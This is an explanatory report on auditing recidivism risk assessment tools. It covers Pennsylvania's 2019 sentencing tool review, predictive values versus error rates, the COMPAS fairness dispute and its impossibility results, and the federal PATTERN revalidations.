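The Carnegie Mellon reviewers focused on the high-risk predictions. They found that 48% of these were wrong, compared with 16% of the low-risk predictions (the published table gives 15%), and concluded that the Commission should use only the low-risk predictions. The Commission called this analysis incomplete. It pointed out that the tool had classed 77% of the people who reoffended as high risk and 64% of those who did not as low risk. It said these figures "debunk the myth" that the tool does no better than a coin flip.

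All of these figures are right, and they inform different decisions. A judge doesn't know whether a high-risk defendant will reoffend, and wants to know how often people with this classification do, which is about half the time. The 77% doesn't help the judge, because it describes only people already known to have reoffended.

A legislator deciding whether to have the tool, or a commission deciding where to set the cut-off, needs the Commission's figures. They show how many future reoffenders the tool would classify as high-risk, and how many people who would not reoffend it would classify the same way. The second figure also matters to a defendant who will not reoffend, who has a 36% chance of being classified as high-risk at this cut-off.

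So the Commission's 77% doesn't answer the reviewers' objection, which was about how far anyone could trust a high-risk prediction. In 2018 the Commission had told the public that it was releasing three measures of accuracy: the AUC, positive predictive values and negative predictive values (the share of low-risk predictions that are correct). The reviewers used these figures, and the Commission's own list also left out the ones it later said they had neglected.

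But the reviewers' conclusion doesn't follow from the 48% either. Because only about a third of the sample reoffended, a random low-risk prediction is right 66% of the time and a random high-risk prediction 34% of the time. The reviewers and the Commission's staff both noted this imbalance. Compared with those rates, the tool improves both low-risk and high-risk predictions by 18 percentage points. The gains match because the two groups are almost exactly the same size, so one group's reoffending rate must be about as far above the average as the other's is below it. Anyone who wants to keep the low-risk predictions and drop the high-risk ones therefore needs a further reason, such as the harm that a mistaken high-risk prediction would do.

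That reason can be written as a formula. Suppose failing to flag someone who will reoffend is *k* times as bad as flagging someone who won't. For a person whose chance of reoffending is *p*, the expected harm of not flagging is *kp* and the expected harm of flagging is 1 − *p*. Flagging does less harm when

p > 1 / (1 + k)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 20%, and if a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, it rises to 80%. The calculation also depends on good calibration, because *p* must be a probability and not just a place in the ranking.

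In Pennsylvania a false alarm is supposed to take up only a probation officer's time, since the judge never sees the risk category. The Commission relied on this when it decided to keep the high-risk group. If judges instead guessed that a flagged defendant was dangerous and sentenced accordingly, a false alarm could mean months in prison, and a sensible threshold would be much higher. A table of predictions and outcomes isn't enough to determine *k*, because *k* depends partly on a value judgment and partly on what judges do when they see the flag.

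### Half the sample at high risk

A more basic problem with the 2019 table is that its high-risk group is half the sample, compared with about 16% under the rule the reviewers examined and about 4% under the adopted rule in the Pennsylvania Code. The Commission did not give the score at which it divided the sample.

The adopted high-risk category holds 4% of the 45,852 people, or about 1,830. Even if all of them reoffended, they would make up only 12% of the 15,454 people who did, far below 77%. The earlier category, which held 16%, could have contained at most about 47% of reoffenders. The false positive rate under the adopted rule must also be far below 36%, because it would be only about 6% even if nobody in the high-risk category reoffended.

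Raising the upper cut-off from 10 points to 12 should make high-risk predictions correct more often, but it also leaves more future reoffenders outside the category. A table that uses a single cut-off near the middle of the scale can't show the size of either effect.

Pennsylvania's categories need a table with three rows, because most people are in the typical group. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of high-risk people and 12% of low-risk people reoffend, and take 1,000 people with the same overall rate as the 2019 sample:

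| Category | People | Reoffended | Did not reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 180 | 22 | 158 |
| Typical risk | 780 | 287 | 493 |
| High risk | 40 | 28 | 12 |

The false positive rate here is 12 out of 663, about 2%, and the false negative rate is 22 out of 337, about 7%. Both rates are low, but 85% of the people who reoffended were in the typical group, so the tool made no high-risk or low-risk prediction about them that could be wrong. An audit of a tool with a middle category should report how many people and how many reoffenders fall into it.

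Small categories are also hard to test locally. A county that sentences 500 people covered by the tool would have about 20 in the high-risk category. If 10 of them reoffended, the observed rate would be 50%, with a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. That is too wide for the county to tell whether its high-risk predictions were better or worse than the state's.

### Rare outcomes

A tool's high-risk predictions become less reliable as the outcome becomes rarer, even if the tool separates people just as well as before. Let *b* be the base rate, *s* the share of reoffenders classed as high risk, and *f* the false positive rate. Then

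positive predictive value = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

A tool might correctly class 70% of the people who have an outcome and 70% of the people who don't. If the outcome has a base rate of 5%, then in a group of 10,000 the tool classes as high risk 350 of the 500 people who have the outcome and 2,850 (30%) of the 9,500 who don't. Only 350 of its 3,200 high-risk predictions are right, or about 11%. At the 34% base rate of the 2019 table, about 54% of the high-risk predictions from a tool with the same error rates would be right.

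When the outcome is rare, most low-risk predictions are correct even if the tool picks people at random. In the same example, 6,650 of the 6,800 low-risk predictions (98%) are correct, compared with the 95% expected from random selection.

Both effects appeared in Pennsylvania's separate scale for crimes against a person. In April 2018, the Commission put the average rate of rearrest for these crimes at 11%. It said that 96% of low-risk predictions were accurate, but that the accuracy of high-risk predictions was unacceptably low. The 96% is less impressive given that 89% of all people had no such rearrest. In July 2019, the Commission agreed with the reviewers that it should drop the scale.

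A better model can in principle make up for a low base rate, but it would have to be much better. If 5% of people have the outcome and the tool still identifies 70% of them, its false positive rate would have to fall from 30% to below 4% for half of its high-risk predictions to be right. The base rate for violence is often around 5%, and in McLean County it was 5.5% of cases.

An auditor also has to follow more people when the outcome is rare. Fazel and colleagues cite guidelines that recommend including at least 100 people with the outcome in any validation sample. That requires a sample of 500 if 20% of people reoffend, and 2,000 if 5% do.

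### What independent validations report

Published studies rarely include enough information for all of these checks. Fazel and colleagues searched for validations of 11 tools commonly used at sentencing, not including Pennsylvania's, and found 36 studies covering 597,665 people in seven countries. For their main analysis, they kept only the 16 studies that had more than 500 people and in which none of the tool's developers had taken part. The AUCs in those studies ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. Six of the 16 tested the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, with AUCs from 0.58 to 0.69.

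Pennsylvania's figure of roughly 0.71 is respectable beside those results, and the Carnegie Mellon reviewers also thought the general scale compared favorably with well-known tools. The comparison makes Pennsylvania's scale look a little better than it should, because the figure comes from the same courts and years as the data the Commission used to build the scale, and tools usually perform less well on new people.

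Only two of the 36 studies reported calibration, both for the Static-99, which predicts sexual reoffending. In one, the ratio of expected to observed reoffenders was 1.9, so the tool predicted nearly twice as many as there were. In the other, the ratio was 1.3, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.96, which is compatible both with good calibration and with predicting almost twice as many reoffenders as there were. Most studies also omitted false positive and false negative rates. Only one plotted how the errors would change with the cut-off, which an agency would need to see before choosing a cut-off.

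AUCs were typically higher in small studies and in studies that developers had co-written, which is a good reason to prefer large external validations. But several tools have few or none. Fazel and colleagues found no eligible validation of two of the 11 tools, and only validations by the developers for two others.

Fazel and colleagues also judged 14 of their 16 main studies to be at high risk of bias. One common fault was that researchers could see only one state's records, so a person who moved away and reoffended would be counted as not reoffending. Other common faults were failing to adjust for unequal follow-up periods and using samples with fewer than 100 reoffenders. The ratings used a checklist from medicine, which Fazel and colleagues concede may be too strict for studies of crime.

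Their description of the evidence as "poor to moderate" is partly subjective. They declined to use standard bands for good and bad AUCs, because the published bands disagree and the right standard depends on how an agency uses the tool. They also cite OxRec, a tool with an AUC of 0.76, as an example of better quality, but that figure comes from a 2016 paper by Fazel and the tool's other developers, a kind of study they excluded from their main analysis. Their finding that 34 of 36 studies gave no calibration figures is much harder to dispute, because anyone can check it by counting.

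Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn (2025), in *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment*, carried out the first external validation of PATTERN, the tool used to set risk levels in federal prisons, and found it highly predictive. To judge PATTERN's separate cut-offs for men and women, the Bureau of Prisons would need to know what share of people scoring just above each cut-off reoffend, and what share of people who never reoffend score above it.

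## Measuring fairness between groups

A tool that predicts well overall may predict badly for some groups of defendants, and the overall figures won't show it. Auditors therefore calculate the measures of accuracy separately for each group, usually by race and sex, and compare the results. They disagree about which measures must match for a tool to count as fair.

### Three tests

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) sets out three tests that have dominated the debate: calibration within groups, equal positive predictive value (PPV) and equal error rates. Each test is calculated on a different set of people.

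| Test | People the auditor looks at | What should match across groups |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration within groups | everyone with a given score | the share who reoffended, at every score |
| Equal positive predictive value | everyone above the cut-off | the share who reoffended |
| Equal error rates | everyone who did not reoffend, then everyone who did | the share above the cut-off, then the share below it |

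To test calibration, the auditor plots observed reoffending against score for each group and checks whether the lines coincide. The auditor can also use a regression, predicting reoffending from the score alone and then from the score and the group together. If adding the group improves the prediction, the same score corresponds to different reoffending rates in different groups. For the other tests, the auditor fills in a two-by-two table for each group, using the same cut-off.

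A tool can pass the calibration test and still have different predictive values for different groups. Suppose that in both groups 50% of people with a score of 8 reoffend and 70% of people with a score of 9 do, and that both scores count as high risk. If one group's high-risk members are split evenly between the two scores, 60% of them reoffend. If four in five of the other group's high-risk members have a score of 8, only 54% of that group's high-risk members reoffend.

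Chouldechova also mentions a rule that the tool should classify the same share of each group as high risk. She sets it aside because it suits hiring or college admissions better than predicting crime.

All these comparisons rely on somebody's record of each person's race. Bao and colleagues cite research in which officers' records of race were inconsistent for everyone except people they had recorded as Black.

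### The dispute over COMPAS

In May 2016 these tests gave conflicting results for the commercial tool COMPAS, which Broward County, Florida, used when deciding whom to release before trial. *Machine Bias*, a ProPublica investigation by Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), described two people arrested there. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and Black, scored 8 out of 10 after she and a friend picked up a child's bicycle and scooter. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white, scored 3 after shoplifting tools, though he had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse.

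Two cases can't establish a pattern, so ProPublica's reporters requested the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. According to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, they kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and looked for each one in public criminal records up to April 1, 2016, matching by name and date of birth. They checked 400 random cases and found wrong matches in just under 4%. They counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, but left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, and the reporters combined medium and high into a single "higher risk" group.

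| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| **False positive rate** | 45% | 23% |
| **False negative rate** | 28% | 48% |
| **Positive predictive value** | 63% | 59% |

Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a higher score. White defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than Black defendants who reoffended to have had a low score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

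The developer, Northpointe, now called equivant, examined the same data. Its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" ProPublica's conclusion. The company focused on how often each label was wrong. By ProPublica's figures, 37% of Black defendants with higher scores did not reoffend, compared with 41% of white defendants. The tool also ranked people about equally well in both groups, putting about 62% of pairs in the right order.

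In September 2016 Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, raised several more objections. They pointed out that the developers had designed these COMPAS scales for people on probation or parole, not for people awaiting trial. They also objected to merging the medium and high categories, and to treating a difference in average scores as evidence of bias. Psychologists who test for bias in exams ask instead whether the same score predicts the same result in each group, and Flores and colleagues ran that check:

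| COMPAS category | White defendants rearrested | Black defendants rearrested |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

COMPAS does fairly well on this test. Within each category, Black defendants reoffended slightly more often than white defendants, a difference in the opposite direction from the bias ProPublica alleged. The objection about merging categories is weaker, because ProPublica also ran the analysis counting only the high category as high risk. It found false positive rates of 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, a larger ratio than before.

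Both sides used a dataset with a serious mistake in it. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, noticed that the two-year file included people scored after April 1, 2014, whom ProPublica could not have followed for two years. ProPublica had kept these people if they were rearrested and dropped them if they were not. Removing the 998 reoffenders who were wrongly included lowers the two-year recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

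Correcting ProPublica's error does not affect the false positive rates, since everyone wrongly included had reoffended. The false negative rates barely change, because the extra reoffenders had much the same scores as the others. But predictive values fall from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants, so the gap between the groups grows from about four points to about six. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, while the developer's claim of equal predictive value is slightly weaker. Neither Northpointe nor Flores and colleagues had noticed the error.

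Most of this argument concerned only Black and white defendants. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used the same data to compare Hispanic defendants with everyone else, because a tool developed mainly on white people may work less well for other groups.

### Why the tests conflict

ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right about the numbers because the measures are linked. Let *p* be a group's base rate, PPV its positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR its false positive and false negative rates. In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the tool correctly classes *pN*(1 − FNR) of them as high risk. For each correct high-risk prediction there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying by that ratio gives the number of false positives. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the identity Chouldechova uses:

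FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Suppose the PPV is 0.6 and the FNR is 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders classed as high risk | 350 | 210 |
| Others classed as high risk | 233 | 140 |
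| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| **False positive rate** | **47%** | **20%** |

In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because of this gap, a tool with equal predictive values across the two groups was bound to have unequal error rates of some kind.

An agency can choose which measure differs between the groups. It could keep the PPV at 0.6 in both groups and lower the first group's false positive rate to 20%, but the tool would then miss 70% of that group's reoffenders instead of 30%. Chouldechova finds that equalizing false positive rates in the Broward data would also raise the false negative rate for Black defendants to about 70%. Or the agency could accept unequal predictive values. If both groups in the example had a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 30%, a high-risk label would be right 78% of the time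 in the first group and 60% of the time in the second.

Chouldechova thinks unequal predictive values may sometimes be the best option, and even small departures from equality allow quite different error rates. One way to produce such departures is to set a different cut-off for each group, but doing this by race would be legally hazardous in the United States. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?*, explain that courts apply special scrutiny when a government treats people differently because of their demographics. A law's uneven effect on racial groups also matters, but the Supreme Court has held that this effect alone does not make the law unconstitutional.

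Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related theorem that doesn't require a cut-off. They considered three fairness conditions for tools whose scores are probabilities: calibration within each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups. A tool can satisfy all three only if the groups have equal base rates or its predictions are perfect.

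The proof is short. Let *y* be the average score of people who reoffend and *x* the average score of people who don't. In a calibrated tool, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

p = py + (1 − p)x, and therefore p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, this equation gives both groups the same base rate, *p*, unless *y* is 1 and *x* is 0. In that case, both sides are zero for any *p*. Everyone who reoffended would have had a score of 100% and everyone else a score of zero, which no criminal-justice tool comes close to achieving.

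### Whether unequal error rates show bias

Some researchers, including Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel, question whether differences in false positive rates are useful evidence of bias, because the rates depend on how risk is spread within a group as well as on how the tool works.

A tool can be perfectly calibrated for two groups and still have a different false positive rate in each. In an invented example, a perfectly calibrated tool gives everyone in two groups of 1,000 a risk of either 20% or 60%, and classes anyone above 50% as high risk. In group A, 500 people have a 60% risk, compared with 200 in group B. Of the 600 people in group A who do not reoffend, 200 were classed as high risk, a false positive rate of 33%. In group B, the figure is 80 out of 720, or 11%. The false positive rate is three times as high in group A, even though the tool treats people with the same risk identically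 in both groups.

The false positive rate can also improve for bad reasons. If police arrested another 600 people from group A, each with a 20% risk of reoffending, 480 of them would not reoffend. Group A's false positive rate would fall from 33% to 19% without any change in existing scores, only because the police had brought more low-risk people into court.

This argument shows that unequal error rates don't prove bias, but it doesn't show that calibration proves fairness. Suppose a cruder tool gave everyone in group A the group's average risk of 40%. It would still be perfectly calibrated for the group, but with a cut-off of 35% it would class all of group A as high risk, including the 500 people whose real risk is 20%. A tool can produce this result without using race, for example by relying on neighborhood and ignoring facts that distinguish one resident from another.

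Unequal error rates also have consequences even when nobody has designed the tool badly. Chouldechova works out what would happen if a judge always gave the maximum sentence to high-risk defendants and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between two groups would be

(maximum − minimum) × (difference in false positive rates)

Suppose defendants with high COMPAS scores received sentences 12 months longer than those with low scores. At the error rates ProPublica reported, Black defendants who would not reoffend would then serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who would not. Longer criminal records explain only part of this gap. Among non-reoffenders, the odds of a higher COMPAS score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova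 adjusted for age, sex, prior record and the seriousness of the charge. The remaining gap might reflect other risk factors covered by the COMPAS survey, which has more than 130 questions.

The sentencing calculation assumes that judges follow the score mechanically and that a high score leads to more punishment. If a high score led to a place in a good treatment program, the group with more false positives would get more help than it needed, and the other group's missed reoffenders would lose out. If judges ignored the score, the difference in error rates would have no effect on sentences.

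### Base rates and policing

Flores and colleagues say that racial differences in rearrest rates describe "the behavior of defendants and the criminal justice system, not assessment bias". The problem with this defense is that rearrests also depend on policing, so a tool that reproduces racial differences in policing will also look well calibrated.

In the earlier example, 30% of people on probation reoffended in both neighborhoods, but uneven patrols led to reconviction rates of 9% and 4.5%. A tool would pass the calibration test if it predicted 9% and 4.5%, but fail if it correctly predicted 30% for both.

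Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Some of the people an audit counts as false positives have therefore committed crimes without getting caught, which makes the error rates unreliable too.

Arrests may be biased by an unknown amount. Barenstein's corrected base rates are 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants. If both groups reoffended at the same rate and police never arrested the wrong person, police would have to catch Black reoffenders about 1.4 times as often as white reoffenders to produce that gap. That ratio is more plausible for drug offenses than for robbery. Bao and colleagues point to sensitivity analysis as one response. An auditor can repeat the fairness tests with ratios such as 1, 1.2 and 1.4, and report whether the conclusion changes.

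### PATTERN and its yearly reviews

The federal First Step Act of 2018 requires audits of this kind for PATTERN, the tool that sets risk levels in federal prisons. The Justice Department must review and validate the tool every year, publish the results, and reduce any disparities it finds as far as possible. PATTERN has four scales, predicting general and violent recidivism separately for men and women. Eligible prisoners can earn 10 days of credit toward early release for every 30 days of approved programs or activities. Those in the minimum or low category on both of their scales can earn another five days.

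The first review found mistakes in the tool itself. The Bureau of Prisons began using PATTERN in January 2020. The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, says its consultants reported discrepancies a year later in some of the measures the developers had used to create the tool. The Bureau corrected scoring errors on its forms but kept the old weights while the consultants rebuilt the tool with corrected data. The new version did not take effect until April 2022, so for more than two years prisoners' scores depended on weights derived from faulty data. A validation that accepted the developers' data without checking it would have missed these errors.

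The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) covers 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019. General recidivism meant any rearrest, except for most traffic offenses, or any return to federal custody. Over three years, the AUCs ranged from 0.745 for violence by women to 0.776 for general recidivism among women, higher than those of most sentencing tools that Fazel and colleagues reviewed. The AUC for general recidivism was 0.80 for white men, 0.75 for Black men and 0.73 for Native American men.

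The other measures for this scale vary much more. The last column gives the percentage-point difference in recidivism between each group and white men with the same score.

| Men | Recidivism | False positive rate | False negative rate | PPV | Compared with white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43% | 19% | 37% | 72% | n/a |
| Black | 50% | 41% | 23% | 66% | 6.6 lower |
| Hispanic | 42% | 23% | 39% | 66% | 4.3 lower |
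| Native American | 72% | 41% | 25% | 83% | 12.5 higher |
| Asian | 28% | 12% | 37% | 67% | 9.3 lower |

PATTERN overpredicts general recidivism for Black, Hispanic and Asian men relative to white men, and underpredicts it for Native American men. The results for women are similar. Among women with the same score, recidivism was 7.9 points lower for Black women and 4.4 points lower for Hispanic women than for white women, and 11.1 points higher for Native American women. The overprediction for Black women had grown from 6.9 points a year earlier.

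Rearrest data probably make the overprediction of Black men's risk look smaller than it is. If police arrest Black men more readily than white men for the same conduct, the gap in actual offending between Black and white men with the same score would be wider than 6.6 points.

The identity that explains the COMPAS dispute also shows how much of PATTERN's problem comes from base rates. The ratio between two groups' false positive rates is the product of three other ratios, one for each part of the formula. Here are those ratios for Black men compared with white men on PATTERN's general scale, and for Black defendants compared with white defendants in ProPublica's original table:

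| Ratio, Black to white | COMPAS | PATTERN |
|---|---|---|
| p / (1 − p) | 1.63 | 1.32 |
| (1 − PPV) / PPV | 0.85 | 1.32 |
| 1 − FNR | 1.38 | 1.23 |
| **False positive rate** | **1.91** | **2.14** |

The difference in predictive values widens the gap in false positive rates for PATTERN, because a higher-risk classification is wrong more often for Black men, whereas it narrowed the gap for COMPAS. With equal predictive values and equal false negative rates, Black men's false positive rate under PATTERN would have been about 25% instead of 41%. The National Institute of Justice, citing Chouldechova, correctly notes that no tool can satisfy every definition of fairness when base rates differ, but this result explains only part of PATTERN's gap. The Institute's "leading concern" about the tool is that its scores mean different things for different groups.

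Calibration and false positive rates lead to opposite conclusions about the scale for violence among men. Black men were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be rearrested for violence than white men with the same score, so the scale underpredicts their risk and appears too lenient toward them. But their false positive rate was 47%, compared with 29% for white men, so by that measure the scale appears too harsh. Unequal policing could produce some of the apparent leniency.

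A risk scale that ignores sex tends to overstate women's risk. In Broward County, which did not use COMPAS's separate version for women, 47.5% of women rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men rated high-risk. Separate scales for men and women avoid this problem, which is also the usual argument for giving men extra points, as Pennsylvania does. Separate scales can still have unequal error rates. PATTERN's general recidivism scales missed 64% of the women who reoffended and 30% of the men who did, and their false positive rates were 11% for women and 29% for men.

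Some groups are too small for any of these tests. The 2024 report includes 96 Asian women, only one of whom was rearrested for violence. The scale had placed her in the lower-risk group, so its false negative rate for Asian women is 100%.

The department has tried to reduce the disparities. The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) reports that in April 2022 the Attorney General raised the cut-off between low and medium risk on the general scales. More people from minority groups qualified for the extra credit, and most racial gaps in eligibility narrowed. But moving a cut-off can't correct overprediction, because it doesn't change the scores. A Black man and a white man with the same score still have different chances of rearrest. Participants in the department's engagement sessions suggested predicting reconviction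 instead of rearrest. The Institute hopes this might help, but in 2024 it did not know when the data would be ready.

Labrecque and colleagues reach much the same conclusions in their 2025 article. PATTERN was accurate for all five racial and ethnic groups but overpredicted recidivism for some and underpredicted it for others. Labrecque and Hester are also the Institute's consultants for the official reviews, so the article is not an independent check on them.

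Another limitation of all the official reviews up to 2024 is that they tested PATTERN on people who left prison before it came into use, by calculating the scores those people would have had. The Institute said its next review would cover releases from October 2019 to September 2020, which would include the first prisoners whose scores could have affected their release dates. It warned that the pandemic and the unrest of 2020 might have changed both releases and arrests.

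### Weighing the errors

Even with perfect data, the comparison between groups would depend on how bad each kind of error is. On PATTERN's general scale, the number of mistakes per 1,000 men was:

| | White men | Black men |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly in the higher-risk group | 108 | 203 |
| Reoffended from the lower-risk group | 160 | 113 |

If a false alarm and a missed reoffender are equally bad, the tool does worse for Black men, with 316 mistakes per 1,000 compared with 268 for white men. If missing a reoffender is three times as bad as a false alarm, the tool does worse for white men, with a weighted total of 588 compared with 542 for Black men. The totals are equal when missing a reoffender is about twice as bad. Chouldechova cites estimates that range from 2.6 times as bad to more than 15.

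Adding the errors together also hides who suffers from them. A prisoner wrongly placed in the higher-risk group who completes 360 days of programs can lose 60 days of credit, and his family waits two months longer for him. When the tool misses a reoffender, the harm falls mainly on the victim of the new crime, who may belong to any group. These people have good reasons to weigh the errors differently, and an auditor can't settle their disagreement by calculation.

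## From results to recommendations: the Pennsylvania review of 2019

An agency that commissions an audit usually wants advice as well as measurements, and to give advice, someone has to judge how much the errors matter. In Pennsylvania, a team of master's students made that judgment first. The members of the Commission on Sentencing then made it again and reached the opposite conclusion on two of the four recommendations.

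### The brief

In December 2018, staff of the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing asked Carnegie Mellon University to have a team of master's students at its Heinz College review the proposed tool. According to the Commission, the students were to check its earlier analyses, evaluate the tool's validity, accuracy and fairness, and suggest design improvements. Staff also asked the team to examine the effect of removing gender from the tool, because witnesses at public hearings had raised constitutional objections to using it.

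The team's report, which Pruss lists under seven names, arrived in May 2019. Staff at the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing wrote two responses and separate memos on the high-risk cut-off and on gender, all of which the commission lists on its research page. On June 13 the commissioners approved a revised proposal, and in July they published the students' four recommendations with their own answers.

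| Recommendation | Commission's decision |
|---|---|
| Use the general scale only to identify low-risk people | Refused |
| Drop the scale for crimes against a person | Accepted |
| Raise the general scale's high-risk cut-off from 10 points to 12 | Accepted |
| Remove gender from the general scale | Refused |

Judge Sheila Woods-Skipper chaired the Commission, and its members included a law professor and several elected politicians. In a statement, Senator Sharif Street (2018) named four state legislators as members, including himself.

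### Using only the low-risk category

The students found that 48% of high-risk predictions were wrong, compared with 16% of low-risk ones, and concluded that 48% was too high. Court records can establish the error rate but not whether it is too high, which depends on what happens to the people the tool wrongly flags. Nobody had yet used the tool to help sentence anyone.

The commissioners judged the same error rate acceptable, especially since judges would no longer see the risk category. On that view, a false alarm takes up some of a probation officer's time, while dropping the category could deprive a defendant of a place in treatment.

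Hiding the category also disadvantages low-risk defendants, the people the legislature most wanted judges to divert from prison. If the tool flagged only them, judges could take every flag as a sign that the person was unlikely to reoffend. By printing the same words for both groups, the Commission protected high-risk defendants from a label but took a favorable one away from low-risk defendants. Accuracy figures cannot determine which group should be disadvantaged, and the commissioners made that choice by keeping both groups and the single notation.

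### Dropping the scale for crimes against a person

The students advised against using this scale for any purpose, even to identify low-risk people. The commissioners had already voted to drop its high-risk category, because it produced too many false alarms. That was the same kind of value judgment about error rates that they refused to make about the general scale.

The data had shown for some time that the scale for crimes against a person was weak at identifying high-risk people. The commissioners had kept its low-risk category because a judge who learned that a defendant was at high risk of reoffending in general might be less severe on learning that the same person was at low risk of a crime against a person. That reason disappeared when a change to the judge's form meant that judges would see neither label. The general scale would flag the defendant anyway, and the commissioners agreed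 to drop the other scale altogether.

### Moving the high-risk cut-off

The students presumably proposed raising the high-risk cut-off as a fallback in case the Commission rejected their first piece of advice, since a higher cut-off makes sense only if the high-risk category is kept. The Commission agreed that high-risk predictions would become more accurate, but it was concerned that the category would shrink from about 16% of people to slightly less than 5%, so judges would receive far fewer recommendations to seek more information. The Commission would also be abandoning its standard-deviation rule for setting cut-offs. Despite these reservations, the commissioners voted for a cut-off of 12 points.

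An auditor can calculate the size and accuracy of the high-risk category at every possible cut-off. Of every 1,000 defendants, about 160 would have been flagged as high risk under the old rule, and about 40 are under the adopted one. Whether the other 120 are better off depends on how courts would have responded to the flag. It might have led to a useful report and a place in a treatment program, or it might have made a judge suspicious and led to a harsher sentence. The commissioners had to choose a rule without evidence about which was more likely.

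Using the old rule still meant making that choice. Placing the cut-off one standard deviation above the average roughly fixes how many people the tool classes as high risk, regardless of the harm each kind of error does. An agency that follows such a rule accepts whatever balance of errors results. The Commission defended the rule on the grounds that it kept politics out, which is a reason to prefer a consistent procedure but not to think the resulting cut-off is the right one.

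The Commission didn't say in its published answer how much more accurate the smaller category would be, and critics kept using a figure from before the change. The ACLU of Pennsylvania wrote that the adopted tool's high-risk label was accurate only about half the time, "no better than a coin toss". That figure matches what the students found in May, when the cut-off was still 10 points, so it probably understates the accuracy of the category that courts now use.

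### Keeping or removing gender

In the Commission's data, 35% of men and 26% of women recidivated, which is why the tool gives men an extra point. The students recommended removing the point, and the Commission published a comparison of three options:

| Option | Scores counted as typical risk | Women classed as low risk | Women classed as high risk | Women flagged in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
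| Keep the point for men | 5 to 9 | 30.5% | 7.9% | 38.4% |
| Remove the point | 4 to 8 | 17.3% | 14.0% | 31.3% |
| Separate scales | 2 to 5 for women, 4 to 8 for men | 9.8% | 17.8% | 27.6% |

For men, all three options put roughly 16% in each of the outer categories, or about 32% in total.

Removing a point from men changed the results only for women because of the standard-deviation rule. Men made up 80% of the sample, so taking a point from each of them lowered the average score by 0.8, and both cut-offs moved down by one point. Men's scores also fell by one point, so men stayed in the same categories. Women's scores didn't change, so a woman with 4 points went from low to typical risk, and a woman with 9 points went from typical to high. The percentages imply that about 13% of women had exactly 4 points and about 6% had exactly 9.

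Separate scales would compare women only with other women. A woman would count as high risk at 6 points or more, although women as a group reoffend less often than men. The Commission reported that moving away from the current model would reduce the share of women correctly classified from 78% to 61%, and the positive predictive value for women from 50% to 45%. It gave one set of figures for the two alternatives without saying which one they described. Part of the fall in correct classifications probably comes from classing fewer women as low risk and more as high risk. Low-risk predictions are right more often than high-risk ones, so this shift lowers the overall percentage even if neither kind of prediction gets worse.

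The staff and the commissioners disagreed about whether to remove gender as a risk factor. According to *Pennsylvania's Proposed, Questionably Constitutional, Risk Assessment Instrument*, an article on a Harvard law journal site, the June 13 response to the review accepted the students' advice to remove it. At that day's meeting, a legislator on the Commission moved to keep it, and the motion carried. The only objection came from Rachel López, a law professor at Drexel University, who said that the state constitution clearly prohibits distinctions by gender unless they concern physical characteristics. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Michigan, had warned the Commission in a letter that using gender as a risk factor "plainly violates the Constitution", even if the statistics support it.

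The commissioners' main reason was that removing gender would make the tool less accurate for women without improving it for men. Research on another risk tool supports the claim about women. Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment* summarizes a study whose authors warn that gender neutrality may lead to "overly harsh sanctions for women".

The Harvard article also says that the point helps women by making them more likely to be classed as high risk, and so to qualify for extra screening and services. But the Commission's figures show that fewer women are classed as high risk with the point (7.9%) than without it (14.0%). The point does raise the share of women flagged from 31% to 38%, but the extra flags go to low-risk women.

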